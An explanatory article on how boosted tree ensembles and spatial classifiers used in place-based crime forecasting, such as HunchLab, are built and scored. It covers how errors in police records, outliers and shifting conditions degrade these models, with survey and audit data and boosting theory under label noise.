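# How boosted tree ensembles and spatial classifiers fail in crime prediction

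## How crime-prediction models are built and judged

Crime-prediction models estimate where, and often when, police are likely to record crime. Unlike tools that score individual people by their chance of offending, place-based models divide a city into small areas and rank them by risk, so that a police force can decide where to send patrols. *Artificial Intelligence, Predictive Policing, and Risk Assessment for Law Enforcement* (Berk, 2020) describes this kind of forecasting as largely an exercise in spatial statistics. *Crime Prediction Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Mandalapu, Elluri and colleagues, 2023) reviewed more than 150 papers. Of the neighbourhood-crime studies it analysed, 63% used classification, in which a model sorts cases into classes such as high and low risk. Two thirds used conventional machine learning, the family that includes decision trees, and about a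 fifth used deep neural networks.

Commercial systems are usually harder to examine than academic ones, but HunchLab is an exception. Upturn, a Washington nonprofit that compared several vendors' products, found more public detail on HunchLab than on any of the others. The Philadelphia software firm Azavea built it and first piloted the forecasting version at the start of 2014, according to *HunchLab* (2014), Azavea's guide for police departments. Police in Philadelphia, St. Louis County, and Lincoln, Nebraska, used it, and Philadelphia later hosted a randomized trial of its forecasts. Azavea sold HunchLab in 2018 to the gunshot-detection company ShotSpotter, as Azavea's founder recounts in *Why We Sold HunchLab*. ShotSpotter, now called SoundThinking, still offers software that directs patrols. The technical documents describe the mid-2010s version of HunchLab.

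### From a map to a table

A learning program needs its data in a table, so developers first convert the map into one. Azavea divided the city into a grid of square cells, typically 500 feet on a side, and divided time into hours. Each row of the table represents one cell during one hour. For Lincoln, Upturn calculates that 90 square miles make about 12,000 cells and three years contain about 26,000 hours, which gives 312 million rows.

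Each row holds a set of inputs and one label. The inputs describe the cell and the hour: how much crime police recorded there in the past year, how long ago the last offence was, the distance to the nearest bar, the weather, the day of the week, whether school is in session. The label is the outcome that the model learns to predict, here whether an offence of a given type appears in the records for that cell and hour. A few invented rows show the form:

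| Cell | Hour | Burglaries in past year | Days since last one | Metres to nearest bar | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4071 | Friday, 9 pm | 6 | 4 | 80 | no crime |
| 4071 | Friday, 10 pm | 6 | 4 | 80 | crime |
| 4072 | Friday, 10 pm | 1 | 210 | 190 | no crime |
| 9355 | Friday, 10 pm | 0 | over 365 | 2,400 | no crime |

The labels come from recorded crime, meaning offences that police entered in their files. Azavea's policy was to use reports from the public and leave out arrests. An unreported burglary still enters the table as "no crime", and a burglary filed under the wrong address can make two labels wrong, one in the cell where it happened and one in the cell where it was recorded. Both kinds of error are called label noise. Azavea warned in its *NYPD Predictive Policing Questionnaire Response* that smaller cells amplify faults in the data. For instance, if a force maps every report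 to the middle of the street, a fine grid will show the insides of the blocks as free of crime.

Nearly all the rows are labelled "no crime". Suppose a city of Lincoln's size recorded 6,000 burglaries in three years. Even if no two of them shared a cell and an hour, only one row in 52,000 would be labelled "crime". Statisticians call this class imbalance. Modellers can reduce the problem by using larger cells and longer periods, dropping some "no crime" rows, or giving the "crime" rows more weight. In Upturn's worked example of HunchLab, the model trains on a sample of 4 million rows.

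### Trees, boosting and forests

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. To grow one, the program tries many possible questions and keeps the one that best separates crime rows from the rest, then repeats this within each resulting group. In Azavea's illustration, the first question is whether the cell had any crime of the type being predicted in the past year. If not, a crime today is very unlikely. If so, the next question might be whether one occurred in the past week. Each branch ends in an estimate, roughly the share of crime rows among the training rows that ended up there. Trees handle combinations of inputs well (assaults near bars, but mainly on Friday evenings), and nobody has to specify them beforehand.

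Trees can also split the data too many times. With enough splits, a tree can isolate a single unusual record, such as the only burglary in five years on a quiet street, and base a rule on it. This is called overfitting, which means the model has learned an accident of the training data that will not recur. Trees are likely to overfit to outliers, which are cells or records whose values lie far from those of otherwise similar cases.

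Tree ensembles combine many trees. HunchLab used boosting, which builds them in sequence:

1. Draw a random portion of the rows and grow a tree.
2. Apply the tree to the whole table and note where it goes wrong.
3. Draw another random portion and grow a second tree, this time aimed at the errors of the first.
4. Combine the two, note the errors that remain, and carry on for several hundred rounds.

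Azavea estimates that the finished model amounts to tens of thousands of decision rules. It chose AdaBoost (adaptive boosting), which gives more weight to rows that the trees keep getting wrong and less to rows they keep getting right, so the hard cases have more influence on each new tree.

Unlike a boosted ensemble, a random forest grows each tree independently, on its own random sample of the rows. The program usually considers only a few randomly chosen inputs at each split, then averages the predictions of all the finished trees. No tree is trained to correct another's errors, so an unusual row gets no extra weight, though it may still distort the trees whose samples include it.

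Someone has to decide when boosting should stop. HunchLab's developers used cross-validation. In Upturn's example they divide the 4 million rows into four parts, or folds, of a million each. They train on three folds and score the model on the fourth after one tree, after two, after twenty, and so on up the sequence; then they rotate the folds. On the rows used for training, the fit keeps improving through all 250 rounds. On the held-out rows it is best at around 125, and beyond that point the extra trees are learning accidents. The developers settle on the best number and rebuild the model on all 4 million rows with exactly that many trees. (If they draw the folds at random, next-door cells land on both sides of the split, a weakness that can make the check too lenient.)

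The trees output the probability that at least one crime will occur in the cell. Patrol planners want expected counts, which they can add up across places and hours, so Azavea passed the probabilities through a generalized additive model, a form of regression that fits smooth curves. Azavea assumed that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard one for rare events. The second model also corrects consistent biases. If the trees predict slightly too much crime on Tuesdays, for example, it lowers the Tuesday figures. Typical forecasts are on the order of 0.02 robberies per cell per shift. The most likely outcome in almost every cell is no crime, so the useful output is the ranking of cells.

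Before starting this process, the developers had set aside the most recent data for a final test. Upturn reports that the test period was the last 28 days, while Azavea told the New York police it was 90 days; the documents may describe different versions. The test compared the candidate models with one another and with six simple baselines, which ranked places by recorded crime over windows from the past week to the past year. An analyst could produce such rankings by hand, so there is little reason to use a complicated model that cannot beat them. The developers then rebuilt the best-performing model on all the data, including the test period, and gave it to the police.

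### Spatial classifiers

A spatial classifier is any model that sorts places into classes such as "hotspot" and "coldspot", whether or not it uses a place's position or its neighbours. The term covers HunchLab's trees. An early boosted example from 2014 shows how loosely the term can be connected to the use of location. *Crime Forecasting Using Spatio-Temporal Pattern with Ensemble Learning*, by Yu, Ding and colleagues, aimed to predict residential burglary in a northeastern US city with a method called CCRBoost. The inputs were counts of arrests, commercial burglaries, foreclosures, thefts from vehicles, emergency calls and street robberies in each cell.

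For each month of data, the method first groups cells into clusters. It does so by the likeness of their six counts and leaves geography out, so that two cells at opposite ends of the city can share a cluster. It repeats the grouping with one cluster, then two, and so on up to five, which over twelve months yields 180 clusters. From each cluster it learns a small tree-based classifier, a "local pattern". Boosting then assembles the local patterns into a model for the whole city. In every round the program chains together patterns that must all agree before a cell counts as a hotspot, prunes the chain on separate data to limit overfitting, and gives it a confidence score

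C = ½ ln(W₊ / W₋),

where W₊ is the total weight of the flagged cells that really were hotspots and W₋ the total weight of those that were not.

Suppose W₊ is 0.3 and W₋ is 0.1. Then C is ½ ln 3, or about 0.55. The program divides the weight of each correctly flagged cell by e^C, about 1.73, and multiplies the weight of each wrongly flagged cell by the same factor. Both groups end up with a total weight of about 0.17. Under the new weights, the chain just used does no better than chance on the cells it flags, so the next round has to find a different one. After 500 rounds, the model adds up the scores of all the chains that flag a cell and calls the cell a hotspot if the sum is above zero. If a chain flags a cell where a burglary happened but was never recorded, the program treats that cell as wrongly flagged and raises its weight too.

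### How to score a forecast

Accuracy, the share of rows that a model labels correctly, is misleading when the data are imbalanced. If 95% of 1,000 rows are "no crime", a model that always answers "no crime" is 95% accurate but finds none of the 50 crimes. A second model that finds 30 of the crimes and raises 60 false alarms labels 30 crime rows and 890 quiet rows correctly, so its accuracy is 92%, lower than the first model's.

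Yu and colleagues reported accuracy of about 80% for CCRBoost, and 86% on the coarsest grid, with cells 800 metres wide. They evidently tested the methods on equal numbers of hotspots and non-hotspots, because one rival classifier scored exactly 50% and its other figures match those of a model that calls every cell a hotspot in such a test. The 86% should therefore be compared with the 50% expected from random guessing, not with the example above, and it is a real improvement. It does not show how many false alarms a patrol would respond to in a city where burglary cells are scarce. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because *Examining Deep Learning Architectures for Crime Classification and Prediction* (2018) notes that the data are not public.

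A better measure for rankings is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen crime row a higher risk than a randomly chosen no-crime row. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Because each comparison uses one row of each class, a model can't raise its AUC by predicting "no crime" for every row. However, a city contains many cells, such as lakes and farmland, that any model can rank low. These cells push the AUC up even if the model poorly orders the riskiest cells, where patrols go.

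Police-oriented studies therefore look at the flagged areas directly. The hit rate is the share of crimes that fall inside them. (Some studies count cells with crime instead of crimes.) It rises automatically as a force flags more of the map, and flagging everything gives 100%. Chainey et al. (2008), in *Predicting Spatial Patterns of Crime*, introduced the prediction accuracy index, or PAI, to correct for this. It divides the hit rate by the share of the area flagged, so flagging at random gives about 1. Consider a city of 10,000 equal cells with 200 burglaries in a month:

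| Cells flagged | Share of area | Burglaries inside | Hit rate | PAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20% | 140 | 70% | 3.5 |
| 200 | 2% | 50 | 25% | 12.5 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 2 | 1% | 100 |

The last line shows a flaw in the PAI, since one lucky cell scores higher than any forecast a police force could use. *Considerations for developing predictive models of crime* (2020) gives a similar example, a city whose 15 hotspots cover 42% of the area and contain 83% of the crime. All 15 together have a PAI of about 2, but a model that finds only the top one scores higher. The paper proposes a penalized index with an adjustable weight on area, and with a weight of zero this index is the hit rate. *A Spatio-Temporal Kernel Density Estimation Framework for Predictive Crime Hotspot Mapping* (2020) instead plots the PAI over a wide range of flagged areas. Two PAI values are comparable only if the models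 flagged the same share of the map.

Comparisons across crime types need a further correction, because some crimes are too scattered for any model to catch many of them in a small area. *Burglary in London* (2019) uses an efficiency index, which divides the crimes caught by the most that any forecast could have caught in an area of that size. If the 200 cells with the most burglaries in the table's city held 100 burglaries in total, the forecast that caught 50 would have an efficiency of 0.5. The index does not measure practical value. Wheeler (2019), in *Plotting Predictive Crime Curves*, plotted homicide forecasts that beat chance but doubted that they justified concentrated patrols, because police would have to cover so many areas to reach a substantial number of killings.

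*Public decision support for low population density areas* (2019), a burglary study built for imbalanced data, plots the hit rate against the share of area flagged and calls the area under that curve AUC. This is a different measure from the area under the ROC curve, which is also called AUC, though the two are nearly equal when crime cells are rare.

All of these scores compare a forecast with recorded crime. Berk asks that test data be generated in the same way as the training data, which is right for detecting overfitting. But if a police force under-records crime in one district, test data generated this way will usually have the same gap, and a model that has learned the gap will score well for reproducing it.

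### Neighbours, new places and later years

Spatial autocorrelation is the tendency of nearby places to have similar values, and crime shows it for at least two reasons. Adjacent cells share housing, through roads and often bars. Offences also seem to spread over short distances. Azavea cites work by the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe and colleagues, who found that after a crime the risk rises for the victim and, for a few weeks, for the victim's neighbours. A model can account for spatial autocorrelation through inputs such as recent crime in the surrounding cells. If it does not, its errors may cluster on the map. Spatial autocorrelation also complicates testing, because a test cell beside a training cell is a poor test of how the model performs in new places. *Critical Perspectives on Predictive Policing*, a university lecture (Lassiter, 2026), covers spatial autocorrelation and the failures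 of ordinary cross-validation on spatial data.

A model may also face conditions unlike those it learned from. One such change is input shift, in which the mix of places or conditions changes but the relation between conditions and crime stays the same. Suppose cells with five bars have the same burglary risk in two cities, but the second city has many more such cells. A model trained on the first city can still estimate the risk in these cells correctly if its training data included enough of them. If the second city has cells with forty bars and the first had none above twelve, a tree will treat forty bars the same as twelve, because trees do not extrapolate.

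Under relation shift, the same conditions go with a different level of crime. For example, Upturn, citing the company behind HunchLab, reports that low ground near water may indicate a rich area in one city and a poor one in another. A rule that ties shoreline cells to burglary could therefore hold in one city and fail or even reverse in another, and more data from the first city would not reveal the problem. Relation shift over time is also called concept drift. A change in police practice can cause it even when offending stays the same. If a force opens an online form for reporting theft, the same number of thefts on a street may produce more crime records than before. A static model, which is not retrained after deployment, cannot adjust to such changes.

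### The four alleged failures

Critics say that boosted trees and spatial classifiers fit errors and outliers in police records as if these were real patterns of crime, and that they ignore similarities between neighbouring places. They also say that the models are less accurate in districts and cities unlike those in the training data, and that they lose accuracy over time as crime and the way it is recorded change.

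## Surveys and audits of errors in police records

An offence may be missing from the training data or recorded incorrectly. The victim may never tell the police. The police may take the report but open no crime record, or open one under the wrong offence. The recorded address or hour may also be wrong. Researchers measure these errors in different ways, and their estimates of how common the errors are vary widely.

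### Crimes that nobody reports

Statisticians estimate unreported crime by asking the public about it. For the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS), US interviewers ask a national sample of people aged 12 and over which crimes they have experienced and whether the police found out. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* give the latest reporting rates by offence:

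| Offence | Share reported to US police, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 75% |
| Robbery | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 69% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 41% |
| Simple assault | 40% |
| Other theft | 25% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 24% |

A model of vehicle theft can be trained on at most about three quarters of the offences it is meant to predict, and a model of other theft on at most about one quarter.

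The figures for violence call for some caution. In 2024 the Bureau split its sample between an old questionnaire and a new one, so each estimate was based on fewer interviews. The share of violence, excluding simple assault, that was reported to police rose from around half to over 60%. In *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*, the crime analyst Asher thinks the smaller sample is the most likely reason.

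The old questionnaire probably also missed some crime. The 2024 figures from the new questionnaire, published in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026), come to about 128 property crimes per 1,000 households, excluding vandalism, compared with the Bureau's 98 under the old one. Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, observes that the gap between the two versions is generally wider for crimes that often go unreported. Truman and Tapp give no reporting rates, but if most of the extra incidents never reached the police, the true rates are lower than those in the table.

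According to the Office for National Statistics' *User guide to crime statistics for England and Wales* (2026), an estimated 42% of the crimes covered by both the national crime survey and police records were reported to the police in the year to March 2026, with large differences between offences. The survey is also an imperfect measure. Among these comparable crimes, police recorded 1.66 times as many offences as the survey's estimate of reported ones, and 2.62 times as many for violence. The Office attributes most of the gap to differences in coverage and method. The survey leaves out victims under 16 and people living outside ordinary households, and it caps the number of repeat incidents it counts for one victim.

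Neither survey can show which grid cells the missing crimes occurred in. The English one gives a fair idea of how much crime is missing, but it aims for at least 585 interviews in each police force area (London's two forces count as one), and a force area can contain many thousands of cells.

### Reports that police do not record

Inspectors measure this error by sampling reports that reached the police and checking whether each one led to the crime record that the rules require. The best-known audit is *Crime Recording: Making the Victim Count* (2014), by HMIC, the police inspectorate for England and Wales. Inspectors examined 6,880 reported crimes from all 43 forces and estimated that police had failed to record 19% of reported crime, or more than 800,000 offences a year. The shortfall was 33% for violence, 26% for sexual offences and 11% for burglary.

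HMIC also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a crime record and judged 664 of them wrong. It blamed weak supervision and poor knowledge of the rules. The inspectors looked for deliberate manipulation and found little hard evidence of it, though some forces accepted that pressure to meet targets had distorted their recording in the past.

The 19% figure is now out of date. *How effectively do the police record crime?*, by the same inspectorate (now called HMICFRS), estimates that forces recorded 94.8% of reported crime in 2023–25, including 93.6% of violence and 95.9% of sexual offences. It also estimates that forces miss about 285,000 crimes a year. This calculation takes the 5.31 million offences recorded in the year to March 2025, removes the 2.3% that police should not have recorded, and treats the remainder as 94.8% of the true total. *Review of the quality of police recorded crime statistics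 for England and Wales*, by the statistics regulator's head, Humpherson, likewise found significant improvements since 2014. The regulator withdrew the figures' accreditation in 2014 and has restored it only for homicide.

The national average hides some large gaps. When police closed an incident as antisocial behaviour aimed at a particular person, HMICFRS found that they had recorded only 51.9% of the crimes it contained. Half of the missing ones were harassment. Forces differ as well. The Office for National Statistics lists an accuracy of 82.6% for Hertfordshire, inspected in 2024, and 98.1% for neighbouring Essex, inspected in 2025. At those rates, the same number of reports would produce about 16% fewer crime records on the Hertfordshire side of the border. (Inspectors later returned to the forces they had rated inadequate, Hertfordshire among them, and found improvement.)

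### Offences in the wrong class

Auditors check classification by comparing the details of a case with the offence on the record. In 2014 HMIC found that 96% of records were correctly classified, so misclassification was a much smaller error than failure to record.

Misclassification can still cause a large error in the count of a single offence. A 2014 *Los Angeles Times* investigation by Ben Poston and Joel Rubin found that the city's police department had classified nearly 1,200 violent crimes as minor offences in the year ending in September 2013. Many were stabbings or beatings filed as simple assault. Correct filing would have raised the city's count of aggravated assaults by about 14%. Such errors would have little effect on a model that predicts assaults of every kind, because the record is still in the right cell, but a model of aggravated assault would train on "no crime" labels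 for some cells where stabbings had occurred.

Police records can also omit offences when everyone follows the rules. If an intruder breaks into a home and assaults the occupant, police in England and Wales generally record only the more serious crime, while Scottish police record both. The English rules usually give stalking and harassment priority over other offences reported at the same time, but HMICFRS found that forces often record the other offence instead.

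Police forces also define offences differently. Until a recent clean-up, some English forces counted a threat such as "I will get a knife and stab you" as knife crime even if there was no knife, while others did not. The Home Office now supplies software that searches the text of crime records for offences that officers flagged wrongly or failed to flag. According to the Office for National Statistics, 41 forces were using it for knife crime by March 2026.

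### Wrong places and default addresses

To put a crime on a map, police software converts the address into coordinates, a step called geocoding. The usual measure of its quality is the match rate, the share of records for which the software finds a location. In *Geocoding Crime and a First Estimate of a Minimum Acceptable Hit Rate* (2004), Jerry Ratcliffe deleted more and more records at random from well-mapped crime data and tested when the map of crime by census area became significantly different from the original. He estimated a minimum acceptable match rate of about 85%. In *Minimum Geocoding Match Rates* (2020), Andresen, Malleson and colleagues used data from several countries and found that the minimum depends on the number of crimes and the number of areas, and is generally lower than earlier research had suggested.

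Both studies removed records at random. Real failures are unlikely to be random, because the software fails more often on particular kinds of place, such as parks, new estates and unnamed paths. A city with a 95% match rate could still lose most of the records of crime in its parks. The match rate also counts addresses matched to the wrong street as successes.

Some location errors are deliberate. To protect victims' privacy, the UK's open crime data move each offence to the nearest point on a fixed list. Most of these points are the middles of streets, and each must serve either at least eight postal addresses or none. Tompson, Johnson and colleagues compared the published points with original police coordinates in *UK Open Source Crime Data* (2015). The published data were reliable for census areas of roughly 1,500 residents but much less so for postcodes. A grid of 200-metre cells is closer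 to the postcode case, since a short shift can move a burglary into another cell. The Office for National Statistics notes that crimes with no usable location do not appear on the public map.

Default addresses distort the count in a single cell more than other errors do. A clerk who doesn't know where an offence happened may enter the address of the police station where the victim reported it, or of the hospital that treated the injury. Software may also assign a default location to an address it can't match. In 2009 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the city's public crime map showed a dense cluster of offences near City Hall because the mapping system was placing unmatched addresses there.

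Even a low error rate can create an extreme outlier when unmatched records default to one address. In a city with 10,000 cells and 20,000 recorded thefts a year, the average cell has two thefts. If 2% of the thefts default to the police station, its cell gains 400. A tree can isolate that cell with a few splits, and the rule will test well because next year's unmatched thefts will go to the same address. A model that flagged only this cell would have a hit rate of at least 2% on 0.01% of the area, a PAI of 200 or more, but it would send patrols to the police station.

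Hospitals and shopping centres have plenty of real theft, so deleting every extreme cell could remove accurate records. An analyst has to look instead for many records with identical coordinates and then read some of them.

### Uncertain times

Many victims don't know when the crime happened. A family that leaves home at 6 pm on Friday and finds a broken window at 6 pm on Sunday can tell the police only that the crime happened sometime in those 48 hours. In a table with hourly rows, whoever prepares the data has to choose one of 48 rows, and a wrong choice mislabels both the chosen hour and the actual one.

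Analysts often use the start, end or midpoint of the window. Another method, aoristic analysis, spreads the crime evenly over the whole window, here as 1/48 of a burglary in each hour. Ashby and Bowers compared the methods in *A Comparison of Methods for Temporal Analysis of Aoristic Crime* (2013), using security-camera footage to establish the true times of 303 bicycle thefts from railway stations. Aoristic analysis recovered the peak hours well, as did picking a random time within each window, while using the start, end or midpoint gave misleading results. However, neither of the successful methods recovers the true time of an individual theft, which an hourly label requires.

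Late recording is a separate problem. HMICFRS found that English and Welsh forces recorded 78.1% of crimes within 24 hours. A model that updates every night will therefore treat some cells where crimes occurred the previous day as crime-free until the late records arrive.

Very long recording delays can create outliers in a time series. The English homicide index dates each killing by the year in which police recorded it. The Office for National Statistics explains that 173 killings committed over many years by the doctor Harold Shipman appear in the year to March 2003. Ninety-six deaths from the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster appear in the year to March 2017.

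### Blurred maps and moved peaks

How much these errors distort a map depends on whether they fall evenly across it. Suppose every burglary has the same 41% chance of reaching the records, independently of the others. A cell with four burglaries then has a 12% chance of showing none (0.59⁴). Such random error makes neighbouring cells hard to rank, but the districts with the most burglaries still tend to rank highest. Adding more years of data reduces the error.

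Error that varies by neighbourhood can change which district comes out on top:

| Burglaries | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | 100 | 80 |
| Recorded, if 40% reach the records in both | 40 | 32 |
| Recorded, if 35% do in A and 50% in B | 35 | 40 |

In the last row, the peak has moved to the safer district, and ten more years of records would only make this error look more certain. The peak can also move when residents of both districts are equally willing to call the police, if the map combines all thefts and the mix of offences differs between the districts. At the US reporting rates for 2024, a district with 100 vehicle thefts produces 75 reports, while a district with 200 other thefts produces 50.

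Test labels drawn from the same records share this error. Under the unequal rates in the table, district A has 56% of the burglaries committed but only 47% of those recorded, so a forecast that sends patrols to district B scores higher (53%) even though it covers fewer of the actual burglaries (44%). The same would happen in any later month in which the reporting gap persisted. Detecting the error requires evidence collected independently of the police. The Office for National Statistics, for instance, compares recorded knife crime with hospital admissions for assault with a sharp object. Few cities have comparable data for individual blocks, so researchers have turned to simulated cities in which they set the reporting rates themselves.

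Inspectors also count missing records without testing how the resulting wrong labels affect a particular model. A 5% shortfall spread evenly over a city might barely change the ranking of cells, while the same number of missing records concentrated in two or three districts could push those districts off the patrol list. The effect also depends on how the trees use the affected rows. One false "no crime" label hardly changes an estimate averaged over 10,000 rows, but it can halve an estimate based on two recorded crimes.

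## Mathematical results on boosting with wrong labels

The damage one false label can do to a boosted model depends on how much weight the program gives that label. For AdaBoost, the method HunchLab used, a few lines of algebra are enough to derive this weight.

### AdaBoost's weight update

Each label y is +1 for "crime" and −1 for "no crime", and every tree outputs +1 or −1. The boosted model multiplies each tree's output by a coefficient c, adds the results into a score F, and predicts crime where F is positive. The product yF, called the margin, is positive where the model is right and strongly negative where it is confidently wrong. *Additive Logistic Regression* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2000) showed that AdaBoost in effect adds trees one at a time to reduce the exponential loss, the sum of e^(−yF) over all rows. Each row's share of that sum is its weight in fitting the next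 tree.

Suppose the next tree misses rows that hold a share err of the weight. Adding the tree with vote c multiplies the loss on the missed rows by e^c and the loss on the other rows by e^(−c), so the total becomes

err · e^c + (1 − err) · e^(−c).

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

c = ½ ln((1 − err) / err),

the same form as the confidence score in CCRBoost. Equal terms also mean that the missed rows hold exactly half of the weight after the update. They held err before it, so the weight of each missed row grows by a factor of 0.5/err.

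Take a table of 1,000 rows, each starting with 0.1% of the weight, and suppose every tree has a weighted error of 0.3. A missed row then gains a factor of 5/3 in each round, and a correctly classified row keeps 5/7 of its weight. A false label that every tree misses grows quickly:

| Rounds missed in a row | Share of total weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 16.5% |
| 12 | 46% |

A tree with an error of 0.3 cannot miss a row that holds 46% of the weight, so the thirteenth tree has to reproduce the false label. The rule it uses to do so also applies to every cell with similar inputs. Ten false labels that the trees miss together become too heavy to all be missed sooner, going from 1% of the weight to 36% in seven rounds.

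The growth depends on the trees missing the row in every round. A row that they miss every other round reaches only 0.24% after ten rounds. Friedman and colleagues also noted that in many examples AdaBoost's test error levels off as trees are added, although one might expect it to rise. But they illustrated this with a simulated problem without label noise, in which the best possible classifier would have made no mistakes.

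### Loss functions and confident mistakes

Gradient boosting generalises the method to other losses. Each new tree fits the slope of the loss at every row, so the steepness of the slope plays the part of AdaBoost's weight. Most current programs use the logistic loss for yes-or-no labels, which is ln(1 + e^(−yF)). The two losses treat well-classified rows almost alike but differ enormously on confident mistakes:

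| Margin | Weight under exponential loss | Weight under logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 20 | 0.95 |
| −6 | 403 | 0.998 |

Under the exponential loss, one falsely labeled record with a margin of −3 offsets about 148 correctly classified rows with a margin of 2, while under the logistic loss it offsets eight. AdaBoost's score is half the log-odds of crime and the logistic score is the full log-odds, so a margin of −3 means more confidence in AdaBoost. Using a common scale would change the comparison little, because the logistic weight never exceeds 1. This limit is why modern gradient boosting for classification is less exposed to false labels than AdaBoost.

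Models of crime counts have no such ceiling. Consider a leaf that contains 20 cells, 19 with two recorded crimes each and one with 40. Under the usual Poisson loss, the leaf's best single prediction μ minimises the sum of μ − y ln μ over the cells. Setting the slope to zero gives 20 = 78/μ, so μ is 3.9, the average count. The model therefore predicts 3.9 crimes for every cell, which is nearly double the true level in 19 of them and about a tenth of the count in the other. Squared error gives the same prediction. If the 40 came from a clerk entering a default address, one wrong count has raised the prediction for every cell in the leaf. A count of 400 would have raised it to 21.9.

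### Long and Servedio's theorem

Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that replacing the exponential loss with a convex loss that grows more slowly does not, in the worst case, solve the problem of wrong labels.

The theorem covers every convex loss that meets some mild conditions. Convexity means that the slope never gets gentler as the margin falls. The loss must also never rise as the margin grows, must approach zero for large positive margins, and must have a continuous slope that is negative at zero. The exponential and logistic losses both qualify. The booster assigns votes to a fixed set of base classifiers, and noise flips each label independently with the same probability, which can be any value between 0 and one half. For every such loss and noise rate, there is a data set that the booster can classify perfectly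 without noise, but with noise it misclassifies half the examples.

The data set has only four examples, all of them truly positive. The two base classifiers return numbers between −1 and 1:

| Example | Copies | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalizer | 2 | γ | −γ |
| Puller | 1 | γ | 5γ |

Here γ is a small number that depends on the loss and the noise rate. Classifier 1 alone classifies all four examples correctly. Without noise, the booster can drive the loss towards zero by repeatedly increasing that classifier's weight.

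With 10% of the labels flipped, AdaBoost's loss and γ = 0.05, classifier 1 would need a vote of 20 to give the penalizers a margin of 1. The flipped copies of the large-margin example would then have a margin of −20, where the exponential loss is about 485 million. Classifier 1's vote therefore has to stay low to keep the loss down, which leaves the margins of the penalizers and the puller close to zero. These examples account for most of the remaining loss. Increasing classifier 2's vote reduces it, because each increase raises the puller's margin five times as much as it lowers each penalizer's.

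The loss reaches its minimum at votes of about 1.27 and 2.01. Each of the two penalizers then has a margin of 0.05 × (1.27 − 2.01), or about −0.04, so the booster misclassifies two of the four examples even though it has minimised its loss correctly. The average loss at that point is 0.84, compared with 0.87 for the best vote using classifier 1 alone.

A learner that chose the rule with the fewest mistakes would avoid this failure. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains that random flips at rate η preserve the expected ordering of candidate rules, because they turn a true error rate of e into η + (1 − 2η)e. With 10% flips, the correct rule disagrees with 10% of the noisy labels and the booster's rule with 50%. But finding the rule with the fewest mistakes can be computationally hard, and convex losses are an easier substitute.

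Early stopping does not help, because Long and Servedio can rotate the four points so that the bad minimum lies exactly along one base classifier. They show that the loss falls fastest in that direction, so the booster reaches the bad minimum in its first round and stays there.

A fixed cap on the total of the votes also fails, on a different data set with two kinds of example. For small γ, the loss is almost a straight line over the permitted range. The booster therefore gives all the votes the cap allows to the classifier that suits the slightly more common kind, and misclassifies the other kind. Long and Servedio doubt that a cap that adapts to the data would work, but they leave the question open.

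They also ran boosters on larger artificial data sets with 21 yes-or-no classifiers and 10% of the labels flipped. Training error averaged 33% for AdaBoost and 30% for LogitBoost, an early logistic booster, although a plain majority vote of the 21 classifiers gets every clean label right.

### The reply, and what it means for trees

Many later papers took the theorem to mean that convex losses, or boosting itself, cannot handle noisy labels. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) had already cautioned that it was unclear whether robustness is a property of the loss, the algorithm or the combination. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the failure to the model class, linear separators, which classify by a weighted sum of fixed inputs.

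The preprint of that paper, *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), gives the argument in detail. It first extends the theorem to losses that treat the two classes differently. It then introduces a boosting algorithm, ModaBoost, that can build either linear separators or decision trees with the same convex losses. On Long and Servedio's data, the linear version can do no better than random guessing. The tree version classifies all four examples correctly even before its first split, because a tree without splits gives them all the same estimate, which is 90% positive when 10% of labels are flipped. Long and Servedio's two classifiers cannot give every example the same answer.

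The more general argument concerns the leaves. If a share p of the rows in a leaf are truly positive, random flips at rate η change the expected share to

η + (1 − 2η)p.

When 10% of labels are flipped, a leaf that is 80% positive appears to be 74% positive, and one that is 30% positive appears to be 34% positive. No leaf crosses 50%, and the leaves keep their order.

The proof assumes that the program trains on every possible case, so the shares are exact. Real leaves can be small enough for random flips to make the majority label wrong. If the correct label for every row in a leaf is "no crime" and each label has a 10% chance of being flipped, the majority is wrong 10% of the time in a leaf of one row, 0.9% of the time in a leaf of five, and less than once in a million in a leaf of 25.

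A boosted sum of trees lies between the two results. It is a weighted vote, like Long and Servedio's classifiers, but it draws on a far richer set of rules. Long and Servedio explain that a richer set helps because a model free to take any form can keep its confidence equally low everywhere, so no single error adds a large loss. Tree depth therefore matters, since a one-split tree on a yes-or-no input is essentially one of the classifiers in their experiment, and a booster restricted to such trees can fail in the same way. Deeper trees can tell the groups of examples apart and estimate each one separately.

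Mansour and colleagues prove their general result for a single tree, and they leave open whether similar breakdowns exist for the combinations of loss, algorithm and model that people use in practice. Neither theorem establishes how much accuracy an ordinary boosted model of a few hundred trees loses when labels are flipped at random, so that has to be measured by experiment.

### Newer noise-tolerant boosters

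Since 2024, theorists have further developed smooth boosting, which caps each row's weight at a fixed multiple of its starting value. With a cap of ten times the starting value, the false record in the AdaBoost example could never hold more than 1% of the total weight. *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting* (2024) presents smoothness as a remedy for AdaBoost's known weakness under noise. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) extends the guarantees to "nasty" noise, in which an adversary chooses which records to corrupt. According to Long and Servedio, smooth boosters tolerate noise only up to a rate that depends on γ, so they can tolerate little noise on hard problems.

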